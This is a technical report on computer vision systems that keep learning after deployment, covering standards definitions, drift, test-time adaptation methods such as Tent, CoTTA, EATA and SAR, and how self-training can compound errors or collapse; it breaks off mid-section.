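# Computer vision systems that keep learning after deployment: how they work, how they fail and what standards require

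## What it means for a vision system to learn after deployment

A computer vision system takes images from a camera and produces an answer about them, such as whether a weld has a crack or a face matches a stored photograph. Most of these systems are trained and tested before they ship, and then behave the same way until the maker issues a new version. Some keep adjusting themselves in use, based on the images they receive on the factory line or at the roadside, often with nobody checking the adjustments. In this report, post-deployment learning means any change that a system in use makes to its own model from the data it receives. The learning is autonomous when no person approves each change.

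### What a vision model is

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A vision model is a mathematical function that converts this grid into scores, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. In classification, the model assigns one label to the whole image, such as "scratched" or "undamaged". In detection, it labels each object it finds and marks the object's location, usually with a box, so one image can yield a dozen results or none.

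Training sets the model's weights. Developers collect images and label each one with the correct answer. A program compares the model's output with the label, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then measure the model's accuracy on test data, which consists of images not used in training.

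The finished model's output for a new image is called a prediction. A note in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards organisations, points out that a prediction need not concern the future. The standard also cautions that "ground truth", the usual name for the correct labels, does not imply that the labels match the real world. Both people and machines mislabel images.

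Developers normally save a model once it does well enough on held-out images and then stop modifying its weights, according to *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), a US Navy paper on tracking aircraft carrier decks by camera. They usually fix the list of classes and the alarm threshold at deployment too, but the lighting, the lens and the products on the belt can still change.

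### Locked and adaptive models

When makers of medical software began to propose products that learn, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

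In symbols, a locked model computes y = f(x; θ), where x is the image, y the answer and θ the weights, and θ stays put. An adaptive model comes with an update rule U as well, which makes new weights from the old ones and from recent data D:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D(t))

The FDA divides adaptation into "learning", when the algorithm computes how to change, and "updating", when the new version goes into use. A camera that learns all week and updates on Sunday leaves time for a test between the two stages, but one that updates after every frame leaves practically none.

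A vision system is locked if use alone does not alter its behaviour, even if its manufacturer can still modify it. In a 2019 statement, FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised by then were generally locked and that their manufacturers modified them.

### Retraining, continuous learning and test-time adaptation

In periodic retraining, the maker's staff gather and label newer images, train and test a new version of the model away from the installed system, and then send it out. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on a fixed calendar from "informed" retraining, which starts when a monitoring tool finds that recent data differ significantly from the training data. The maker can train on only the newest images or on everything collected. Either way, the model is not adaptive, because every installed unit stays locked between releases.

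ISO/IEC define continuous learning as incremental training that takes place on an ongoing basis while the system is in operation, and list "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms. The definition depends on when the training happens, and doesn't require labels from people, anyone's approval, or an improvement in the model. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines continual machine learning more strictly, as adapting to new data while retaining prior knowledge. A camera system that learned to recognize a new defect but stopped recognizing an old one would therefore meet the ISO/IEC definition but not FDA's.

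The contents list of Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), an identical adoption of the ISO/IEC text, places "Continuous learning" (clause 5.11.9.2) under "Retraining" (clause 5.11.9). On that arrangement, continuous learning is a type of retraining. A contract clause that permits "retraining" and cites the standard could therefore cover both a quarterly release and a camera that updates its own model every hour.

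Test-time adaptation is a narrower term for updating a deployed model on the same unlabelled images it is making predictions about, as it makes them. This fits the ISO/IEC definition of continuous learning if the changes build up from one image to the next. If the software instead restores the original weights before each image, nothing accumulates, and the model may even be locked by FDA's definition, since the same image always gets the same answer (barring any randomness in the procedure).

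The research literature doesn't separate these categories sharply either. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes retraining as becoming continual learning once it restricts which weights can change, to protect earlier abilities, and lets partial changes accumulate. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a paper on automated inspection, calls regular offline retraining "conventional" continual learning. A product with "continual learning" on its data sheet may therefore never change between releases.

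### Four questions that place a system

The first thing to establish about a system is which parts of it change after deployment. The weights are the obvious candidate, but a system may instead alter its normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads a network uses to rescale the values passing through it), its stored templates (the reference images or numerical summaries it compares with a new image) or its thresholds. A maker can truthfully state that the weights are frozen while everything else changes. If the software recomputes its normalisation statistics from the last hundred images, the same photograph can produce different results at noon and at dusk, so the model is not locked in FDA's sense.

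Labels may come from a person or from a later event, such as a part failing a pressure test. If neither provides them, a model can. A pseudo-label is a system's own prediction that it trains on as if it were the correct answer. Goodman and colleagues group unlabelled images by similarity, either to extend existing classes or to form new ones, and warn that mislabelled images can lower overall performance.

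Whether a human must approve an update can depend on a software setting. Goodman and colleagues built a prototype that keeps one set of weights in reserve while an active set continues to learn. The active set replaces the reserved set only if it meets safety and performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or, where the operator has chosen to maximise performance, performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement, unless someone has switched that requirement off. Without that requirement, the learning is autonomous in the sense used here. ISO/IEC 22989 calls a process that runs without human intervention "automated" and reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control.

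Finally, systems differ in whether all units change together. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), distinguishes customisation, in which a site picks from settings that the maker has already validated, from localisation, in which the model is retrained on local data. If each camera learns from its own surroundings, the cameras soon have different models.

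The systems below are invented, but none of the designs is exotic.

| System | What changes | Source of labels | Who approves | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection camera with quarterly releases | Weights | Human inspectors | Maker's release team | Together |
| Door reader that refreshes a face template after each match | Stored templates | The system's own match | Nobody | Each on its own |
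| Roadside camera that rescales its values to the current weather | Normalisation statistics | None needed | Nobody | Each on its own |
| Bottling-line camera that proposes a new alarm level | Threshold | Operator's accept and reject decisions | Operator | Each on its own |

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or in the right answers, compared with the training data. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs: how probable it is to meet a particular image x together with a particular right answer y. That joint probability splits in two ways:

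P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Any of three distributions can change after deployment: P(x), which describes the images the system receives; P(y), which describes how common each answer is; and P(y|x), which describes the right answer for a given image.

A new lens changes P(x), the distribution of input images. The parts on the belt and their correct labels stay the same, but every image is a little sharper or more distorted. This can make a real model less accurate, because it has learned the boundary between classes only where it had training images. IEEE's *Concept drift* describes a change in P(y|x), the probability of each label given an image, as the case that actually harms predictive performance, because only then does the ideal boundary have to shift, but that reasoning holds only for an ideal model. Goodman and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits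 rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. It scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees but 22% on digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees, although the correct labels had not changed.

A defect that becomes rarer changes P(y). Microsoft's *Understanding and adapting to data drift* gives the example of a collection of animal pictures that comes to hold more cats. The effect on an inspection camera is easy to underestimate. Suppose a camera catches 95% of defective parts and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 2,000 parts in 100,000 are defective, it raises 1,900 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so about half its alarms are right. Now the supplier improves and only 200 parts are defective. The camera raises 190 true alarms and 1,996 false ones, and fewer than one alarm in eleven is right. Neither the model nor the look of a defect has changed. (The kinds of drift overlap here: when defects become rarer,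 a doubtful-looking mark is also less likely to be one, so P(y|x) moves as well.)

A changed definition of a defect changes P(y|x) directly. If a plant decides that scratches shorter than two millimetres are acceptable, the correct label for a photograph of such a scratch changes from "reject" to "accept", even though the photograph is the same. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) notes that the correct label for a stored transaction can change in the same way. It adds that when the new definition is already known, waiting for prediction failures to reveal it wastes information. A camera that learns from unlabelled images has a more basic problem, because the images contain no information about the plant's decision and someone has to supply it.

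Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* uses the term for any change in the joint distribution, while *Trimming the Risk* uses it only for changes that invalidate what the model has learned and calls other changes "data drift".

### Why makers want learning in service, and what it does to a certificate

A locked model can become less accurate even though it doesn't change. IMDRF describes medical devices whose outputs grow less accurate as the patterns in their training data become less representative of a site. FDA lists new diseases and shifts in clinical practice among the causes. Sending a person to collect and label new images at every site is slow and expensive, whereas the deployed camera already captures images. Learning after deployment could also fit the model better to local conditions, such as a hospital's patients or a factory's lighting.

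There is some evidence that learning after deployment can work. When Goodman and colleagues fed their prototype a stream of gradually rotating digits, it stayed accurate well beyond its original range if it retrained and replaced its data quickly. On a stream they class as fast-changing, retraining made no significant difference. The trial was small, with results averaged over three runs on tiny grey images. The step sizes of the two streams also overlap (10 degrees in the fast one, 5 to 20 in the slow one), so it is hard to tell how much change such a system can handle.

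The drawback is that a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. When an assessor measures the accuracy of f(x; θ), the result does not cover the model that U will have produced by next month. In FDA's terms, the same input can give one output at time A and another at time B, after an update, and the later output may differ from the one the regulator originally cleared. A locked model's certificate can also become outdated, but only because conditions change around the model; it still describes the model in use.

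One answer is to test again from the beginning. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires that retraining on new data comply with all of its training and testing requirements. A maker with four releases a year can do that, but nobody can do it by hand for a camera that updates every minute. The IMDRF draft may offer another answer. For models that update themselves, it suggests telling users about the update process and the parameters or objectives that guide it, which shifts the focus from the weights to the rule U. The section on product law discusses how far the law accepts this.

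### Standards and conformity assessment

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised standards body, that sets out common rules, characteristics or vocabulary. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of ISO/IEC 22989, warns that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

CEN-CENELEC (2023), the European standards organisations, adopted the ISO/IEC text as a European Standard that "shall be given the status of a national standard". This requires national standards bodies to publish or endorse the text, but places no obligation on camera makers.

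A technical specification sets requirements for a product or process, and it too is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. ISO also uses the term for some of its own publications, which typically cover subjects not yet ready for a full standard and may contain only guidance. For example, ISO describes ISO/TS 24971-2, on machine learning in medical devices, as guidance on applying the risk-management standard ISO 14971. It does not change that standard's requirements. According to its scope, a model may need retraining and can learn continuously from patient data.

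A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. A product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The maker may prove compliance another way, though this usually takes more work.

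Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it under a law, a standard or a purchase contract. Depending on the product and the law, the maker may carry out the assessment and sign a declaration, or an independent body may have to examine the product or the maker's quality system and issue a certificate. Assessment is compulsory when a law makes it a condition of sale or a buyer writes it into the contract.

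## How a deployed model updates itself without labels

A deployed camera usually has no correct labels to learn from, so its update rule needs a substitute. Simple systems treat whatever stays in view as part of the background, or treat a face close to the stored one as the owner's. More complex ones use the statistics of recent images or the network's own predictions.

### The running average in a surveillance camera

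Many fixed surveillance cameras detect objects by comparing each new frame with a stored picture of the empty scene, called the background model. One photograph of the empty scene won't do for long, because daylight changes and people move the furniture. The software therefore blends a little of every new frame into the stored picture:

B(t) = (1 − a) B(t−1) + a I(t)

Here I(t) is a pixel's brightness in the new frame, B(t) is its stored brightness, and a is a small number that sets how fast the stored brightness changes. If I(t) and B(t) differ by more than a threshold, the software marks the pixel as part of an object.

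Suppose the floor has a brightness of 100 and someone leaves a dark bag on it, with a brightness of 40. If a = 0.0005, each frame closes 1/2,000 of the remaining gap between the stored background and the bag. After n frames the gap is 60 × 0.9995ⁿ, which reaches 30 at about n = 1,386. At 25 frames a second, that takes about 55 seconds, and if the threshold is 30, the camera then stops marking the bag as an object. When the owner collects the bag ten minutes later, the camera marks the bare floor as an object for about 55 seconds.

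Dividing *a* by ten would keep the bag visible for about nine minutes, but the camera would also take ten times as long to adapt to a change in the light. The camera cannot distinguish an abandoned bag from a new litter bin at any value of *a*, because both are dark objects that arrived and stayed.

### New templates in face unlock

A face-unlock system stores a template, a list of numbers that a network computes from the owner's face at enrolment. It computes a new list at each attempt and unlocks if the two lists are close enough. Because people grow beards and change their make-up, the system may add templates over time.

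Apple's security guide page *Facial matching security* describes two ways in which Face ID updates itself without labels. After a successful match, Face ID may use the newly computed template for a limited number of further matches, if its quality is sufficient, and then discard it. If a face comes close to matching but fails, and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID captures the face again and adds the new template to the enrolled data. It deletes that template after a finite number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching against it or resets Face ID. The page doesn't give the number of matches or the threshold for "close".

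In the first case, the system's own match is the only evidence that the new template belongs to the owner. In the second, a person supplies something like a label by typing the passcode, but this proves only that the person knows the passcode. By Apple's description, a brother who looks similar enough and knows the passcode would also meet the conditions. The expiry rules would limit how long his template remained if it went unused.

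### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many vision networks keep their normalisation statistics in batch normalisation layers. For each channel (the network's response to one kind of visual feature), such a layer computes

output = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights learned in training. An ordinary deployed network uses the μ and σ of its training images. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces them with the values for the current batch, meaning the group of images that the network processes together.

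An invented example shows why this can help. On clear days, a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The edge of a car produces the value 14, which the layer normalizes to (14 − 10)/4 = 1. In fog, the mean drops to 6 and the standard deviation to 2, and the same edge produces 8. With the clear-day statistics, the layer computes (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, as if there were no edge. With the fog statistics, it computes (8 − 6)/2 = 1, the same value as in clear weather.

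Some versions instead blend each batch into a running average, μ ← (1 − λ)μ + λμ(t), according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). This is the same formula the surveillance camera uses, applied to values inside the network instead of pixels.

The method depends on a representative batch. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies three conditions that make the estimates unreliable: batches of only a few images, batches that mix several kinds of disturbance, and batches dominated by one class. Video easily produces batches dominated by one class because consecutive frames show much the same objects. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, mostly use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. This avoids the problem of unrepresentative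 batches, but it also leaves few or no batch statistics to re-estimate.

### Rewarding confidence: Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step to this rescaling. Their method minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c. Tent computes how H would change with each γ and β, and adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

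With two classes, a prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and one of 90% against 10% has 0.325. Tent therefore rewards the move from 60% to 90%. The formula contains no correct label, so the reward is the same whether the favoured class is right or wrong. An ordinary training loss, −ln p(correct class), treats the two cases very differently:

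| | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Tent's loss | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| Loss with a label, if the favoured class is right | 0.511 | 0.105 |
| Loss with a label, if the favoured class is wrong | 0.916 | 2.303 |

Tent works to the extent that confident predictions tend to be correct. The Tent paper reports that, on small, artificially degraded photographs in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were more often right and heavier degradation raised entropy. The evidence that lowering entropy also lowers the true loss was weaker. Across 75 combinations of degradation type and severity, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement.

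Tent updates only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In tests, updating all the parameters never beat the unadapted model. Tent also learns from whole batches, because with a single image it could reach zero entropy trivially by putting all the probability on one class. By default, it makes its predictions before it updates, so each batch affects only the predictions for later batches.

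### Learning from a slower copy: CoTTA

A hard pseudo-label is the most probable class, used as the training target. Goodman and colleagues' Navy prototype works similarly but more slowly, adding images with confident predictions to its training data.

A network that generates its own targets easily reinforces its own mistakes. A separate team, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tried to get better targets from a second network. Their method, CoTTA, starts with two copies of the original model, a "student" and a "teacher". The teacher predicts a probability y′(c) for each class, and the student adjusts its weights to bring its own probabilities ŷ(c) closer, by minimising

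L = −Σ y′(c) ln ŷ(c)

The teacher then moves a small step towards the student:

θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ

where θ′ and θ are the weights of teacher and student. If α is 0.999, for example, the student contributes a thousandth of the new teacher at each step, so one bad batch has little effect on the targets. Without this separation, when a model trains on its own probabilities, the loss reduces to Tent's entropy.

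CoTTA also checks how confident the unadapted model is about each image. If its confidence is low, the teacher makes predictions for 32 copies of the image, altered by changes such as blur, noise and flips, and averages the predictions. CoTTA does this only for low-confidence images because averaging sometimes made the predictions for easy ones worse.

Finally, CoTTA gives every student weight a 1% chance of being reset to its original value at each update. After 69 updates, about half the weights have been reset at least once. These resets keep pulling the student back toward the original model for as long as the system runs.

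With a fixed α, a slow teacher stays slow even when its pseudo-labels are good. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes adjusting α to the reliability of the pseudo-labels, estimated from the entropy of the teacher's predictions. This has the same weakness as Tent, because predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong.

### Leaving images out: EATA and SAR

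A system can also select which images it learns from. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which skips an image if the prediction's entropy exceeds 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes the limit is 0.277 nats, so the model must assign a probability of about 92% or more to one class for the image to be used. EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of those it has already used, because they would add little new information.

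On photographs with heavy artificial noise, EATA's entropy filter cut the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of images used for learning from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the redundancy filter lowered the error slightly, to 65.0%, and the number of images to 19,121. The lower error with fewer images supports the team's view that uncertain predictions produce harmful updates. However, the entropy filter can't catch confident mistakes.

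The same group's later method, SAR, tries to make the remaining mistakes less damaging. Niu and colleagues noticed that a few images with very large gradients (the computed weight changes) could ruin a model. SAR keeps an entropy filter like EATA's and minimises the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ: max E(x; θ + ε), for all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where E is the entropy for image x. This steers the model towards a region where a bad step changes the entropy only slightly. If the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously small, SAR restores the original values of the parameters it has been adapting, because a model that gives every image the same answer also has very low entropy.

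The group tested SAR on images that arrived one class at a time, as parts do in a factory that makes one product per shift. A vision transformer had an accuracy of 29.9% without adaptation, 47.3% with Tent, 49.9% with EATA and 58.0% with SAR. Of SAR's three safeguards, the filter raised average accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5%, and the reset raised it to 58.2%. The reset, which returns the model to its starting state, is the crudest of the three, and nearly all of its gain came from snow and frost, on which the model had otherwise failed. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), again lists snow and frost among the few cases that the filter and the search for flat regions don't stabilise.

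### What limits forgetting

A model that adapts to fog may get worse at clear weather. The most direct remedy is replay, in which the system stores some old images with their labels and mixes them into each update. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues note in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that a network trained on old and new data together does not forget, because training optimises its weights for both. They considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

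Most research on test-time adaptation rules out replay, which means training again on the original data. Maharana and colleagues explain that the field assumes these data are unavailable after deployment because of privacy and other data constraints. The assumption suits a buyer who downloads somebody else's model. But the maker of an inspection camera owns its training images and could ship a few thousand of them with each unit, so it may be able to use replay even though these benchmarks exclude it.

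Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a substitute that stores information about the weights instead of images. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after training on the old task A, λ sets how much the old task matters, and F_i measures how important the weight was to that task. The team compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that mattered most. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if F_i is 100, but only 0.005 if F_i is 1.

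The importance F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the version that methods use in practice:

F_i = average of (∂ ln p(y|x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

over pairs of images x and labels y. The full Fisher matrix also covers interactions between weights, which this version ignores.

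Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the error on the first task rose sharply once the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. When the penalty was scaled by each weight's importance, the network learned both. The original derivation covers only two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports doubts about whether the penalty suits longer sequences, which are closer to what a camera meets over years of changing conditions.

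EATA applies the same kind of penalty to γ and β, anchoring them to the original model. Since it has no labelled training data, it estimates importance from a small set of undisturbed images with pseudo-labels. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 of these and found that 300 were enough for stable results. With the penalty, accuracy on undisturbed images stayed close to its original level through a long series of disturbances. But *RDumb* (2023) points out that EATA's published code computes importance from undisturbed images in the benchmark's validation set, which a method without access to the training distribution shouldn't have. A maker who copies the code needs to supply equivalent images.

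### How much accuracy adaptation has gained

Researchers usually test these methods on photographs that software has degraded with one of 15 kinds of disturbance, such as noise, blur or artificial snow, at one of five levels of severity. The best-known sets are CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, made from tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C, made from larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the original Tent paper, Wang and colleagues reported that Tent had an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone and 50.2% for a model trained to resist noise.

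In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues tested the main early methods on a sequence of disturbances, each at the highest severity. They also tested them on real road scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, where the model has to label every pixel. The first three columns below give their reported error rates (lower is better), and the last gives the average overlap between predicted and correct regions (higher is better). All figures are percentages.

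| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Road scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 56.7 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 | 52.0 |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 58.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics accounts for most of the improvement without changing any trained weights. Tent adds no further improvement there, and on CIFAR-100-C its errors accumulate and it does much worse than no adaptation (the next section covers such failures). CoTTA is best in every column, but its advantage over the unadapted model shrinks from 27 points on CIFAR-10-C to about 2 on the road scenes. The two simpler methods do poorly on the road scenes partly because the network used there is a transformer with only one batch normalisation layer.

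Real weather is probably a better guide than artificial noise to what a buyer can expect, and the Tent results also suggest this. Other researchers rebuilt two standard test sets by repeating the original photo collection. Unadapted models made more errors on the new pictures, and Tent didn't help. On one hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. But it helped a model trained on video-game streets to label real ones, raising the overlap score from 28.8% to 35.8%, so its gains aren't limited to artificially damaged images.

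The benchmarks also cover only part of the drift that occurs after a camera is deployed. Maharana and colleagues limit their survey to changes in the input images, P(x), where the classes and correct answers stay the same, and report that most methods make the same assumption. The benchmark scores don't measure how a model handles a new type of defect or a new rule about which scratches are acceptable. The standard test also switches abruptly from one disturbance to the next after a fixed number of images.

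### Recent results and vision-language models

Later methods score higher on the same kind of test. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a successor to EATA, reports 65.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with a vision transformer. Its system resets the model before each type of corruption, which is easier than adapting without resets.

Maharana and colleagues, who reviewed work up to 2026, conclude that the reliable gains come from combining a self-training loss with an explicit guard against forgetting, such as restored weights or a balanced store of recent images. They add that neither pseudo-labels nor entropy is guaranteed to stay reliable when the images change severely. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) calls adaptation a temporary solution and pairs it with an alarm, which the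 section on falling accuracy covers.

Vision-language models can also use text to guide updates. A model such as CLIP converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and classifies an image by finding the class description closest to it. The descriptions can stay fixed while the images change. Maharana and colleagues cite SAT, a 2024 method that uses fixed text representations as anchors, and BATCLIP, a 2025 method that adapts both the image and the text parts of the model. BATCLIP can adjust more, but its reference points can move too. In both methods, the text helps only to the extent that it captures the distinction that matters. The description "a scratched panel" doesn't separate an acceptable scratch from a defective one, and the difference may be a fraction of a millimetre.

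### The cost on a small device

Making a prediction takes one forward pass through the network. Learning also takes a backward pass, which computes the gradients and requires keeping many intermediate values from the forward pass in memory. Niu and colleagues found that Tent, with batches of 64 images, used 5,675 MB of graphics memory on ResNet-50, a common network whose weights occupy about 100 MB. EATA's penalty against forgetting added only 9.8 MB.

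Smaller batches save memory, but Tent then estimates its statistics from too few images. With one image at a time, its accuracy on heavily noisy photographs fell to 0.1%, compared with 2.2% without adaptation. Using a sliding window of the 64 most recent images raised it to 29.5%. At 25 frames a second, a single camera fills that window with less than three seconds of nearly identical images, which vary much less than the shuffled photographs in the test.

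Running time can differ about 500-fold between methods. On a data-centre graphics card, Niu and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 50,000 images with Tent and 115 with SAR, or a little over two milliseconds per image. MEMO, which adapts to many altered copies of each image and then resets, took 55,980 seconds, or more than a second per image. A camera recording 25 frames a second has to process each one within 40 milliseconds to keep up, on a far weaker processor. CoTTA has to store the original model, the student and the teacher, and may run the teacher 32 extra times on a difficult image. *CRoP* (2024), a paper on personalising models that interpret human sensor data, warns that the extra computation in methods like CoTTA can cause delays in time-sensitive uses.

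Researchers have designed lighter methods for such devices. Maharana and colleagues describe MECTA, which replaces batch normalisation with a layer that needs less memory, and EcoTTA, which attaches small trainable networks to the original model. A third method, FOA, uses only forward passes to adjust a small extra input to the network, which suits devices that can run a model but lack the resources to train one.

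## How self-updating goes wrong, by accident and by attack

All of these update rules treat the model's own output as evidence of what is in the image. If the output is wrong, the update builds the mistake into the weights or stored templates, making similar mistakes more likely. The first mistake can come from fog, an unusual batch of parts, or someone trying to teach the system something false.

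### Small errors that compound

Suppose a camera system scores each part by how dark its surface is. Of every 620 parts, 600 are good, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 60, and 20 are scratched, with scores spread evenly from 60 to 80. The system rejects anything above a boundary of 60, so at first all its answers are correct. After each batch of 620, it retrains on its own answers by moving the boundary to the midpoint between the average score of the accepted parts and the average score of the rejected parts.

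The first averages are 30 and 70, so the boundary drops to 50, and the camera rejects 100 good parts from the next batch. The software counts those parts as scratched, which pulls the average of the rejected group down from 70 to 57.5 and lowers the boundary again.

| Rounds of retraining | Boundary | Good parts rejected, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 188 |
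| 3 | 36.6 | 234 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 259 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 271 |

The boundary eventually settles near 31.6, and the camera rejects 284 good parts per batch, even though neither the parts nor the lighting changed. The halfway rule suits two groups of similar size and spread, but these groups differ in both, and the mistakes it causes become training data that leads to more mistakes. If the scratched parts were the large, widely spread group, the camera would pass scratched parts as good under the same rule.

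Skipping doubtful images, as EATA does, helps less once the boundary has moved. A good part with a score of 58 starts two points from the boundary, so a confidence filter would probably skip it. After five rounds, the part is 25 points on the wrong side of the boundary, and a filter switched on then would accept it as a clear example of a scratch.

### Averaged teachers postpone the problem

CoTTA and related methods take their pseudo-labels from a teacher, a slowly moving average of the model that is learning. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that this only delays the damage. Writing out the average after n updates shows why:

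θ′(n) = αⁿ θ(0) + (1 − α) [αⁿ⁻¹ θ(1) + … + α θ(n−1) + θ(n)]

Here θ′ is the teacher, θ(0) is the original model and θ(1) to θ(n) are the successive versions of the student. The original model's share of the teacher is αⁿ. With the usual α of 0.999, this share falls to half after 693 updates, which takes about half an hour for a camera that records 25 frames a second and learns in batches of 64. After 5,000 updates, or about three and a half hours, the share is below 1%.

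Each student update consists of the step that correct labels would have produced plus an error term from wrong pseudo-labels. The teacher incorporates both, and the error makes its later pseudo-labels worse, which enlarges the next error term.

The usual tests are too short to show this. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA's self-training loss, without its other safeguards, on the ImageNet-C disturbances. The model averaged 27.3% accuracy over one pass through the sequence, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, but only 7.9% over twenty passes. With the teacher frozen at its original weights, the twenty-pass average was 31.3%.

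They then tested four complete methods on five long image streams with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, the adapted model ended up at least one percentage point less accurate than the unadapted one. With a frozen teacher, this happened three times, always with the smaller batch. They also counted negative flips, which are images that the original model got right and the updated model got wrong. The rate of these flips rose over time in most experiments with a moving teacher and stayed level with a frozen one.

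A frozen teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On the twenty-pass ImageNet-C test with batches of 64, full CoTTA scored 52.8% with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. Over 100 passes, however, even a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual fell well below the frozen one. The choice of method therefore depends on how long the system will run, which test-time adaptation papers seldom specify.

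### Collapse in long runs

In a collapse, the model gives nearly every image one of the same few labels, an outcome that entropy minimisation rewards. This happens because the model uses the same weights for all images. An update that increases its confidence in "scratch" for one image also raises the score for "scratch" on others. Some borderline images switch to that label, and the next update increases the model's confidence in "scratch" for them too.

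*RDumb* measured how often this happens over long periods. Press and colleagues built a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each image carries two kinds of disturbance and one gradually fades as the other grows. They scored more than 463 million degraded images in advance to keep the difficulty constant throughout a run. The benchmark's 27 runs of 7.5 million images each cover every combination of three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orders of disturbance.

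The table shows average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 network.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty against forgetting | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Reset to the original every 1,000 updates | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

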